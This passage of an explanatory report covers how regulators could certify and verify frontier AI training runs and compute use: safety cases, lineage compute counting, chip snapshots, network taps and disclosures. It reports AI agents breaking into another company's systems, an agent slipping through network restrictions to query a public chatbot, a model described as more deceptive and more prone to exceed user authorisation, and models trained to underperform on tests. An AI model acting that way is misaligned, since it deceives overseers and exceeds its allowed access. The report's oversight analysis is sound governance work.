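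They also think a limit on size would not be enough, because algorithms keep improving. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. An inspector would have to ask Tarn's researchers what they were working on. Although the ban begins with simple arithmetic, it would reach further into daily work than Belfield's approval of a few large runs.

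### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify jurisdictions instead of firms. Belfield's plan has a similar layer, in which an International AI Agency would certify each state's rules for frontier AI, and states without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Tarn would deal with its own national regulator, which the agency would examine.

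This appeals to governments, which would rather not have foreign inspectors reading their companies' code. But a domestic regulator must still judge Tarn and decide whether to approve the run, and the agency must decide whether that regulator is doing its job, which is hard to tell from the text of its laws. Belfield's own plan for the agency eventually includes trial audits and inspections of data centres.

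If the agency withdrew a country's certificate because its regulator had been lax with Tarn, every company and university there would also lose access to new chips. The agency might hesitate to do that over one run, and the threat would matter less to a country that makes its own chips.

### Pausing a run that has started

Once Tarn's run is under way, the body must check that the run stays within its declaration and that Tarn hasn't started another elsewhere. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive ongoing, anonymised usage reports. In one method, the auditor sends cryptographic challenges to chips chosen at random, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip was in use. In an ordinary week at Tarn, 93 percent of the chips are in use, so a late answer would mean little unless the auditor could compare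 it with a list of declared jobs. If the comparison exposed a run that Tarn hadn't declared, the authorities would halt it and might penalise both Tarn and the data centre.

Usage reports can't show that a permitted run has become dangerous, so a scheme could station state inspectors at the run to test the model at intervals, with a fixed share of the compute set aside for them. At 2 percent, they would have 1.44 million of the run's 72 million chip-hours. They could pause the run if the model turned out to be more dangerous than Tarn's precautions could handle, and Tarn could appeal. The run would presumably have to stay paused until the appeal was decided. Tarn could save the half-trained weights, put the chips to other work and resume later, so the main harm from a mistaken pause would be delay, though that could still hurt Tarn badly in a close race.

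The inspectors would need a standard for when to stop a training run. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Inspectors testing a half-trained model will rarely have evidence that strong. A lower standard would let them act earlier but leave more to their judgment, which would give Tarn more reason to want a quick and independent appeal.

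They might also be too slow. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI then extended its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new monitoring, which adds an estimated 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. No off-site official could read the evidence and decide in half an hour. A compute body could let the developer's staff do the pausing and confirm later that they did it, but then its certificate would depend on how well those staff respond, including at night.

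### When the run is over

At the end of the run, Tarn would report the final chip-hour count and hand over a hash of the finished weights and the results of the tests it had promised. The body would compare these with the declaration and issue or withhold the certificate. Withholding it would achieve less than refusing permission at the start, because the model would already exist. Tarn's engineers could use it internally, and thieves could try to steal it.

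The body's remaining power is over release. Under Belfield's plan, a regulator that wasn't satisfied could require more tests, more safeguards around the model or further training on different data. Further training complicates certification because it produces a model that has not yet been certified.

### What a safety case asks the certifier to judge

A safety certifier needs something to examine, and the usual candidate is a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this as a report that explains step by step, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for the context in which it will operate. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. For most AI safety cases the context is deployment, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines the term that way. For a training run, the context is the developer's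 own research cluster.

OpenAI took up the idea on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because new abilities bring new complexity and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

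*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of OpenAI's procedure. The team that wants to train a model must write a case showing that training won't reward cheating or other bad behaviour, that the model can't get out of its sandbox (a sealed computing environment), and that monitors will catch it if it misbehaves. A colleague then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

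Almost everything in such a case concerns how people work. Two runs with the same size, code and data can differ greatly in safety if one takes place in a sealed cluster with an engineer on call and the other has a route to the internet and an alarm that nobody answers. Certifying Tarn's run as safe would therefore mean supervising Tarn. The body would have to decide whether Tarn's reviewers had taken the dissent seriously and whether its engineers would stop a run that had cost millions. It would also have to keep checking, since a sound case may fail when someone changes a network setting.

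A regulator could try to avoid this by reducing the safety case to a fixed list. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company considered it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. An inspector could check for that, for tamper-proof records and for a time limit on answering alerts. But the tighter network restrictions OpenAI announced in August would have passed such a check because they existed, and in September one of its agents still found a gap in them and queried a public chatbot.

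Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following every item on a list of known risks would prove a sufficiently advanced system safe. A fixed list can still be worth enforcing as a minimum, and it keeps the body's reach narrow. The body would then have to certify only that Tarn took the listed precautions, not that the run was safe.

OpenAI currently makes the decision itself. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It names its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the reviewing bodies. Outside assessors began work in November, "complementing our safety cases" in the company's words, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A compute body that issued the certificate would have to repeat enough of the internal review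 to be able to disagree with it.

### Where a run begins and ends

Certifying a training run before, during and after assumes that the run has a clear start and end. Developers train a base model, put it through several rounds of reinforcement learning, release it, and keep adjusting it. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September but hoped to put the same base model through further rounds and build later versions from it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. It isn't obvious whether this counts as one long run, several short ones or a series of new models.

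Approving a run before it starts is difficult because some of the evidence for approval comes from training. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied the model's behavior through smaller-scale training and evaluations. Tarn couldn't gather this evidence if it needed approval before training anything, but if small runs were exempt, it could do a good deal of the training before anyone had agreed to it. Approving the run in stages would help. The body might permit the first tenth, examine the partly trained model, and then decide on the rest.

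A limit on each run also gives developers a reason to divide their runs. Under a ban at $10^{24}$ FLOP, Tarn could train for $9 \times 10^{23}$, save the weights, declare the run finished and start a new one from them. After twelve such runs, it would have a model trained with a total of $1.08 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, though no single run would have exceeded the limit.

The best reply is to count compute over a model's whole lineage:

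$$C_{\text{lineage}}(m) = \sum_{j \in J(m)} c_j$$

Here $J(m)$ is the set of all training jobs whose results went into model $m$, and $c_j$ is the compute that job $j$ used. Each job counts once, even if it contributed by two routes. Tarn's divided run would break the limit in its second part. The European Commission already counts in roughly this way when a developer trains its own model further. Suppose Tarn trains its base model, abandons one round of reinforcement learning, releases the result of another and then updates it monthly. In units of $10^{24}$ FLOP:

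| Job | Starts from | Compute of the job | Lineage total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | Nothing | 104 | 104 |
| Reinforcement learning, abandoned | Base model | 15 | 119 |
| Reinforcement learning, released | Base model | 20 | 124 |
| Six monthly updates | Released model | 12 | 136 |

The chips did 151 units of work, but the model that customers use has a lineage of 136, because nothing from the abandoned round went into it. (A stricter rule could add the abandoned round too, if Tarn learned from its failure.)

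When compute is counted by lineage, every descendant of a base model that has passed a threshold has passed it too, so a one-hour repair would need the same approval as the original month of training. The body could instead require a new certificate only when the lineage's total has grown by, say, 10 percent since the last one. Tarn's released model would then need its next certificate at 136.4 units, and the seventh monthly update would take it past that level. This would bring the workload back to about two certificates a year for each model line.

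A lineage total works well for a size certificate but is much less helpful for a safety certificate, because a small amount of training can make a model's behaviour worse. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. The lineage total would have gone up whether the model's behaviour had improved or worsened.

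Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a trigger that depends on the model instead of the run. Developers would agree not to cross limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they had reached set milestones in understanding and monitoring AI, as *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

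$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. With such a limit it wouldn't matter how Tarn had divided the training, only what the resulting model could do.

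Perplexity is weakest for the later stages of training, where the boundaries of a run are least clear. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki admitted the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, which outsiders can't verify. A certifier would therefore have to rely on the "other measurements", which someone would have to choose.

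Some rules also start a waiting period when a run ends. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, counted from the end of training. If Tarn updates its model every month and each update restarts a 60-day wait, Tarn will never be able to use the model for that work. If updates don't restart the wait, Tarn could finish a modest model and improve it greatly before the wait ends.

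Tarn could avoid this problem by freezing a version. It would give the body a hash of one exact set of weights, and the waiting period and certificate would apply only to those weights. Tarn could keep training a copy, which would eventually need its own certificate. The frozen version's size, code and data cannot change, so what the body certified about them stays true. But the safety of using the model can change while its weights stay the same, for example if Tarn gives it access to the internet.

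## Checking a declaration without reading the developer's work

Suppose Tarn declares that its month-long run used 72 million chip-hours and hands over a hash of the finished weights. The compute body can count the chips and the hours, but it has only Tarn's word that this work produced those weights. Reading Tarn's code and training data would settle whether it did, but Tarn guards those most closely. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to confirm a declaration while learning little else.

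### Snapshots from the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme that many later ones draw on. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) A large model has too many weights to fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds a portion of them in memory and updates it at every step. Under the scheme, the chip's firmware (built-in software) would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy that portion to Tarn's own storage. It would also record a hash of the copy where Tarn couldn't alter it.

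Inspectors would later pick some of Tarn's chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, Tarn would have to supply a training transcript containing the run's settings, its data in the order they were used, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights) saved during the run. The transcript would go into a sealed cluster that both sides trust. A program there would check that the declared training leads to the weights found on the chip, and then that the run complied with the rule. The inspectors would get the results without seeing the transcript.

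The same procedure could enforce many rules, since the program can compute anything that follows from the transcript. It could add up the training compute, search the data for code that breaks into computers, or run the finished model on a test of dangerous abilities. The inspectors learn little, but Tarn would need to keep transcripts for all the training among its several thousand weekly experiments, because inspectors can't tell from a fragment of weights on one chip whether it came from a huge run or a small experiment.

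Nobody has yet found a transcript check that takes little compute and is hard to fool. Tarn knows what it did, and might use more compute on a false transcript than on the run. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their settings and data before training starts, when they can't know which weights a chip will copy. But in reinforcement learning, developers can't commit to much of the data in advance, because it doesn't exist until the model makes its attempts. This exception matters more now that developers put their models through several rounds of reinforcement learning.

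The firmware also can't easily distinguish model training from climate simulation. Until it can, Shavit would exempt some chips from the logging, so the guarantee covers only the chips Tarn opts in. Many older chips lack the security features the scheme needs and might have to stay outside it permanently.

### How many chips to inspect

If a fraction $f$ of the chips took part in an undeclared run and inspectors pick $n$ chips at random, their chance of finding at least one is

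$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

because each pick misses with probability $1 - f$. Suppose 1 percent of Tarn's chips took part. Then 299 samples give a 95 percent chance of finding one. That 1 percent is 10,000 chips, which at 40 percent utilisation would need about nine and a half months to perform $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a slow hidden run might well be this size. If 100,000 chips took part, 29 samples would be enough, and if only 1,000 did, the inspectors would need 2,995.

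The formula doesn't include the size of the fleet, so 299 samples would work just as well at a company with 10 million chips, provided that 1 percent of the chips had taken part in the hidden run. But a hidden run of the same size would use a smaller share of a larger fleet, and so would be harder to find.

Shavit allows for the chance that an inspected chip holds no snapshot. At one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that spent 30 days on the run has a 95 percent chance of holding at least one, which raises the 299 samples to 314. His full formula also assumes that the developer ran its chips at peak speed, because that would let the developer use the fewest chips. Under that formula, inspectors would need to sample about 600 of Tarn's chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP within 30 days of its end, and about 7,700 a year for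 a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, since snapshots from the first half of such a run look just like those from a permitted run.

Inspecting chips would take a manageable number of staff. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could watch for training runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

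But sampling will not find a chip that isn't on the register. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements and argue that hidden chips will be the first thing to escape detection as dangerous models come to need less compute. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. According to Epoch AI figures the paper cites, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to a particular company. Most of the rest probably belong to ordinary smaller buyers, but an inspector would have to check.

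### Re-running part of the work

The check inside the sealed cluster doesn't have to repeat the whole run. Starting from one of Tarn's checkpoints, the cluster trains for $k$ steps on the recorded data and compares the result with Tarn's next checkpoint:

$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \varepsilon$$

Here $W_{i+k}$ is the set of weights that Tarn recorded, $W'_{i+k}$ is the set that the cluster obtained, and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for error. The allowance is necessary because tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic make the weights from two honest runs diverge.

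Suppose Tarn saves a checkpoint every five minutes, which divides its 30-day run into 8,640 segments. If a tenth of the segments were false, re-running 29 at random would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false segment. The re-runs would take about 242,000 chip-hours, a third of 1 percent of the original run, or ten days on a sealed cluster of 1,000 chips. But Tarn would have to store 8,640 checkpoints, each of which may take terabytes. With hourly checkpoints it would store only 720, but the 29 re-runs would use 4 percent of the original run's chip-hours and occupy the same cluster for four months.

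A successful re-run shows that the declared work happened, but Tarn may also have done work it didn't declare. The body still needs the account of chip-hours to check for that.

Building a cluster that both sides trust may be harder than using it. Tarn must be sure that nothing leaks out, and the body must be sure that nobody has rigged the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order" between rival states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a more optimistic estimate, that governments making a serious effort could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years by installing simple, narrow-purpose hardware and building one mutually verified data centre. A regulator and a company in the same country should find a trusted cluster easier to build, because they can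 agree on a supplier and take disputes to court.

Cryptography might eventually remove the need for a shared cluster. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a computation ran correctly without revealing what went into it. *Zero knowledge verification frontier AI training* notes that earlier systems could prove only that someone had run or lightly fine-tuned a model, and only for models of up to about 13 billion parameters. A company like Tarn trains models many times that size. The paper also argues that no one would use these proofs at the frontier unless they added less than 10 percent to the cost of training.

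### Limiting the traffic between chips

For some rules, the body needs to know only that certain chips are not training a large model. Chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging gradients (the corrections to its weights), while chips that serve customers mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need physical access to install and watch the connections, but would not see any code.

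Sending gradients takes far more traffic than sending text. One set of gradients for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, is 2 terabytes. A connection carrying one megabyte per second could deliver about 250,000 tokens of text each second, but would take 23 days to send the gradients once.

A group of 128 H100s could still train a model by itself. At 40 percent utilisation, it would perform $10^{24}$ FLOP in about seven and a half months and $10^{25}$ in a little over six years. The limit therefore works well against large runs but doesn't prevent small ones. It also can't show where the text goes, and the traffic could look much the same whether the chips are answering customers or making attempts for reinforcement learning.

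Tarn would lose flexibility. Its 250,000 serving chips would be split into about 1,950 separate groups, and it could no longer lend them to its researchers at night, when few customers are awake. Services that handle video would need wider connections, which restrict training less.

Better training methods may undermine this approach, because some exchange data far less often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms, cites startups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In March 2026, the AI research newsletter Import AI (*ImportAI 449*) reported a distributed training run for a model with 72 billion parameters. Ansari found no published analysis of how tight a limit would have to be to stop frontier training without restricting other scientific computing. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap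 and Barten compare still include limits of this kind, perhaps because inspectors can check a cable without seeing anyone's secrets.

### Recording what crosses the network

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Stock exchanges and telecoms companies already use taps. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes routing everything that enters or leaves a group of chips through a device belonging to the verifier. The device would keep only cryptographic commitments, which work like hashes, and the developer would keep the traffic itself.

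The body would then pick outputs to audit. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes a version in which it does this thousands of times a day. The body would identify each output by its hash, and Tarn would send the data needed to reproduce it to a secure computer inside the same data centre. If 3,000 randomly chosen outputs all passed in a day, the body could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of that day's outputs were false. For a service that gives a billion answers a day, that limit would still allow up to a million false ones.

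The audits also limit hidden work indirectly, because an undeclared job is of little use unless its results can get out. Suppose the re-run assigns probability $q$ to the token that Tarn's chips actually sent. The information it fails to explain is then

$$-\log_2 q \text{ bits}$$

The token could carry one hidden bit if $q$ is 0.5, but only about 0.014 bits if $q$ is 0.99. The more closely the body can reproduce Tarn's outputs, the less data an undeclared job could hide in them.

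Present tools are not good enough to check a declaration without reading the developer's work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three measures, and its author would need at least one to work before being confident that checking inference would substantially slow training. The body could account for more than 95 percent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or reproduce outputs so closely that the capacity for hidden messages falls below 0.01 percent. The author knew of no prototype that had achieved any of these.

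In June 2026 Cankaya published *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a design that rival states could fit to existing data centres, and asked specialists to find faults in it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a discussion of the design, includes the suggestion to begin by verifying inference and rely on audits of finished models until the methods for verifying training are ready. That may be sensible, but it would mean examining the models themselves, which these tools were supposed to make unnecessary.

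Taps also make it easy for a body to extend its reach, because the audit computer can run any program on the traffic it receives. The same cables and hashes could be used to confirm that a declared model wrote an answer or to search the answers for a forbidden subject. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) offers its method only as raw evidence of how the chips were used, and leaves others to decide which workloads are permissible. A narrow body would therefore need a fixed list of permitted programs, with Tarn able to object to additions.

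### Guarantees built into the chip

The body could rely on a device next to each chip instead of watching cables. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. This processor would monitor all the data and instructions passing to and from the chip and sign statements about them. The processors on many chips could combine their statements into one, for example that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP. The body would learn that Tarn had stayed under the limit, but not by how much. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the keys used to sign the statements and could also disable the chip.

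This is probably the most private method, and it could also give a body the most power. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could require a firmware update every, say, three months and stop the chip if the update doesn't arrive. Whoever issues the updates could then shut down all of Tarn's chips by not issuing one. But the enforcement function is optional, and anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments could hold the power to set the rules. A body that only needs statements should ask for a version that can't block anything.

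Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory use and power, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and whoever controls the firmware can tamper with them. Ansari would use these counters for domestic regulation of cooperative companies and reserve the sealed design for treaties. The H100 can also prove what software it is running, but according to the review this doesn't yet work for jobs spread over many chips, which include all frontier training runs.

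Estimates of how long this would take vary. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version will work, but expect early ones to be less secure and to check only simpler rules.

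How secure the device must be depends on who might cheat. A company trying to avoid a rule will mostly look for software faults, while a government can take chips apart in a laboratory. Ansari argues that even against governments, the device only has to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, much as the IAEA's seals do. For Tarn and its own regulator, modest protection backed by heavy fines might be enough.

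A secure chip could also prove that Tarn ran a particular test on a model and got a particular score, but it couldn't easily prove that the score reflected the model's full ability. A developer could train a model to do badly on a test, and Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust against this a very difficult open problem.

### What a cloud provider can tell from outside

A provider that rents chips to a developer already collects much of the information a governance body would want. Its billing and maintenance systems record the type of chip, the hours, the power draw and the traffic between machines. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. The provider would not need to look at the customer's code or data.

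Software can also use these records to guess what a job is. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model when customers weren't trying to disguise it. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification* discusses a newer study by Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifier reached 98 percent accuracy even against many attempts at disguise but did much worse when the evader knew how it worked.

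Even a classifier that is 95 percent accurate can be wrong about most of the jobs it flags as large training runs. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs in a week, of which 100 are large training runs, and the classifier labels 95 percent of each kind correctly. It flags 95 of the training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six flags are wrong. A flag is therefore a good reason to question the customer but not to cut off its access to chips.

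Nobody can do even this calculation for power use. Long training runs, climate simulations and other heavy computing all draw a large and steady amount of electricity, and Ansari found no published study that measures how often training is confused with other computing in power monitoring. A body could use the electricity meter to estimate how many chips are busy, but it shouldn't use the readings to accuse a company of training until someone publishes such figures.

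These methods work best when the provider has no stake in the result. Tarn runs its own data centres, so the readings would come from the company being inspected.

### How ready the tools are

In April 2026 Ansari rated each mechanism as deployable now, near-term, needing research and development, or speculative. The ratings for those relevant to a developer's declaration are as follows.

| Tool | Rating | Main gap |
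|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Now | No view of privately owned chips |
| Classifying workloads | Now, if customers cooperate | Reliability against evasion |
| Power monitoring | Now, for rough detection | No published false-positive rates |
| Inspectors on site | Now | Labour, and no continuous view |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Near-term | A network of several dozen trusted servers |
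| Bandwidth limits in the building | Near-term | No agreed limit |
| Proofs from training transcripts | Research and development | No secure and efficient method |
| Counting operations on the chip | Research and development | No working prototype |
| Bandwidth limits built into chips | Speculative | No such chips exist |

Most of the tools that would reveal least about Tarn's work aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare rely on on-site inspectors. A body starting work today would therefore need more access to Tarn's buildings to check the same declaration than one starting in five years.

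Network taps aren't among the 20 mechanisms in the review, but engineers have begun to test them. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines taps with re-running on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing runs racks of H100s on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has an obvious interest in the subject, but the field has most lacked independent attacks with published failures.

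Plan A from *AI 2040* would require far more than this. Its cap on chip production needs little besides a chip register and factory inspectors, which governments could start on now. But its monitoring of data centres would work only if the United States and China each trusted the findings about the other. By Shavit's formula, checking an American stock of 5 billion H100-equivalents for runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP would mean sampling 38 million chips a year, which would take about 38,000 inspectors. Checking for runs of $10^{27}$ FLOP would take about 380 inspectors.

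Ansari cites an estimate that secure chips would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034 if work on them began now. Plan A's rapid growth might make this happen sooner. If production quadruples every year, three quarters of all the chips ever made are less than a year old, so a new security feature would spread quickly once factories had adopted it. The difficult period would be before then, when the two governments would have to rely on people, cameras and cables.

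### Which claims a body can check narrowly

Inspectors need the least access to check where chips are, how many hours they ran, and whether a group of them could have taken part in a large training run. They can settle these claims with a register of chips, a count of hours and a look at the cables. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists location, the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things that can be verified now or soon. Checking that division becomes much harder when one group of chips does both, or when the governance body wants to know whether inference was used to serve customers or to train the next model.

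The board's list also includes where training data came from and whether a developer followed its safety procedures. To check claims like these, a person or a program has to read the developer's files. If a program can test the claim, it could run in a sealed cluster that releases only the verdict. Two of Amodo's examples are of this type: that the model running on certain chips is one that passed agreed tests, and that training is following agreed code and data. A person must still choose the tests and decide whether the code and data are acceptable beforehand.

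The body could not use a sealed cluster to determine whether an experiment was meant to make models more capable, or whether Tarn's safety case was sound, because nobody can write an agreed program that computes either answer. It would have to send people or AI auditors to read code and transcripts.

Even a narrow check may lead to wider ones. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on security and defence, argues that each step taken to provide more assurance may expose valuable information, but limiting that exposure leaves doubts that opponents of an agreement can use to demand more assurance. A failed re-run at Tarn would raise this problem immediately, because the cause might be a false transcript or a faulty chip. The body and Tarn should agree beforehand on how to respond. The first step might be a second re-run on different hardware, followed by a look at the disputed segment alone.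 Inspectors would visit only if neither explained the mismatch.

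## Separating research from customer service in the account

Suppose Tarn moves 100,000 chips from customer service to its researchers one evening. The week's total is still 168 million chip-hours, the declared training run is no larger, and a re-run of its training would still match. A government that wants to cap total compute or the size of single runs has no reason to object. But a government that wants to slow AI research would not learn of the change that matters most to it.

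Limiting final training runs wouldn't much help a government that wants to slow AI research. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models used less than a tenth of its research compute in 2024. Slowing the rest requires knowing how much of a developer's compute goes to research and how much to serving customers.

### What developers already publish

The newest figures come from Anthropic, which published its finances in October 2026 before its initial public offering. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at most 27 percent of this went to serving paying customers and at least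 66 percent to training, research and internal use. A year earlier the shares were about 44 and 52 percent, so the research share grew even as revenue rose fourteenfold.

The other 7 percent is the outlet's upper estimate for free access to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Counting free users as customers brings the customer share to up to 34 percent. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic runs all its work on one pool of compute and hasn't explained how it divides that pool between research and customers. Whether an internal job was a safety test or an attempt to build a better model matters a great deal to a regulator trying to slow research, but hardly matters to investors, who mainly want to know what it costs to serve a customer.

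### When inference is research

Counting training and inference separately wouldn't distinguish research from customer service. All of Tarn's 180,000 agent chips run inference, yet the agents may spend the week writing and testing code for the next model. Dean and Larsen therefore put a company's internal inference in a separate category, which covers evaluations, coding agents and the attempts models make in reinforcement learning. They then divide this category by whether the inference helps make models more capable.

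Tarn could also use customer service for research by training on its customers' conversations or on a model's paraphrases of them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, describes a less visible method. An outside company could, as an ordinary customer, use Tarn's model to generate training data, then grade the data and send it back to Tarn.

Lifland points out that a developer could also do its AI research with a competitor's publicly available model. Tarn's account would then show none of those inference hours, and the competitor's would show them as customer service.

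### The disclosure proposed in November 2026

In November 2026 Lifland proposed that developers regularly publish how they divide their compute, with outside auditors checking the figures. A week later Dean and Larsen set out a procedure. AI Futures Project published both texts, which are meant to achieve "pacing", or delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability.

The developer would begin by logging every workload. For inference, the entry would list the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training. It would also include the transcript, unless the developer has agreed not to keep the customer's data. If an agent inside Tarn launched forty experiments, the agent's entry would link to all forty, so an auditor could follow the work from the agent to the experiments.

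Next, the developer would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. It would use both AI and human reviewers to separate capabilities research, which is work that makes models more capable, from all other workloads. It would also estimate idle time, which includes spare machines, breakdowns and new racks that haven't started work.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented disclosure, and then show the same company after it has moved compute away from capabilities research:

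| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These numbers illustrate the format and don't describe a real company, although the first column is not far from Anthropic's actual division. The 1 percent in the second column is the remainder after the other categories. Dean and Larsen count customer service that feeds training as part of capabilities research, so their headline figures are 66 percent before and 20 percent after. If Tarn also went from 66 to 20 percent, 460,000 of its chips would move to other work.

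The developer might publish such a disclosure every two weeks. It would explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen would start by putting the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, and then move them to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. They think the prospect of punishment would make chief executives and boards check their own figures carefully. It wouldn't stop executives who were willing to lie, or employees who hid work from them.

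The account has to cover all the compute a developer uses, whoever owns the chips. TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can't compete* reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity, roughly twice Anthropic's average monthly bill for all compute in the first half of 2026. It also reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used less than half the capacity of its Colossus data centre in 2025. An auditor who found that much unused capacity in Tarn's account would want proof that the chips had been idle.

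### Drawing a line around capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. The clear cases are experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They concede that it's "hard to give a crisp definition" and there are many edge cases.

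The definition of capabilities compute varies in its wording. Compute falls in this category if it has any positive effect on capabilities, but research is excluded if its effects on them are "minimal", and internal inference counts as safety work if its effects on them aren't "significant". An experiment with a small effect could therefore fall inside or outside the category.

Suppose Tarn's safety team trains a model to admit when it is unsure of an answer. Users get fewer false answers, but a model that notices its own mistakes may also write better code. On the strict reading, this is capabilities research, and so is much other safety work. On the looser reading, someone has to estimate how much better the code will be, perhaps before the team knows.

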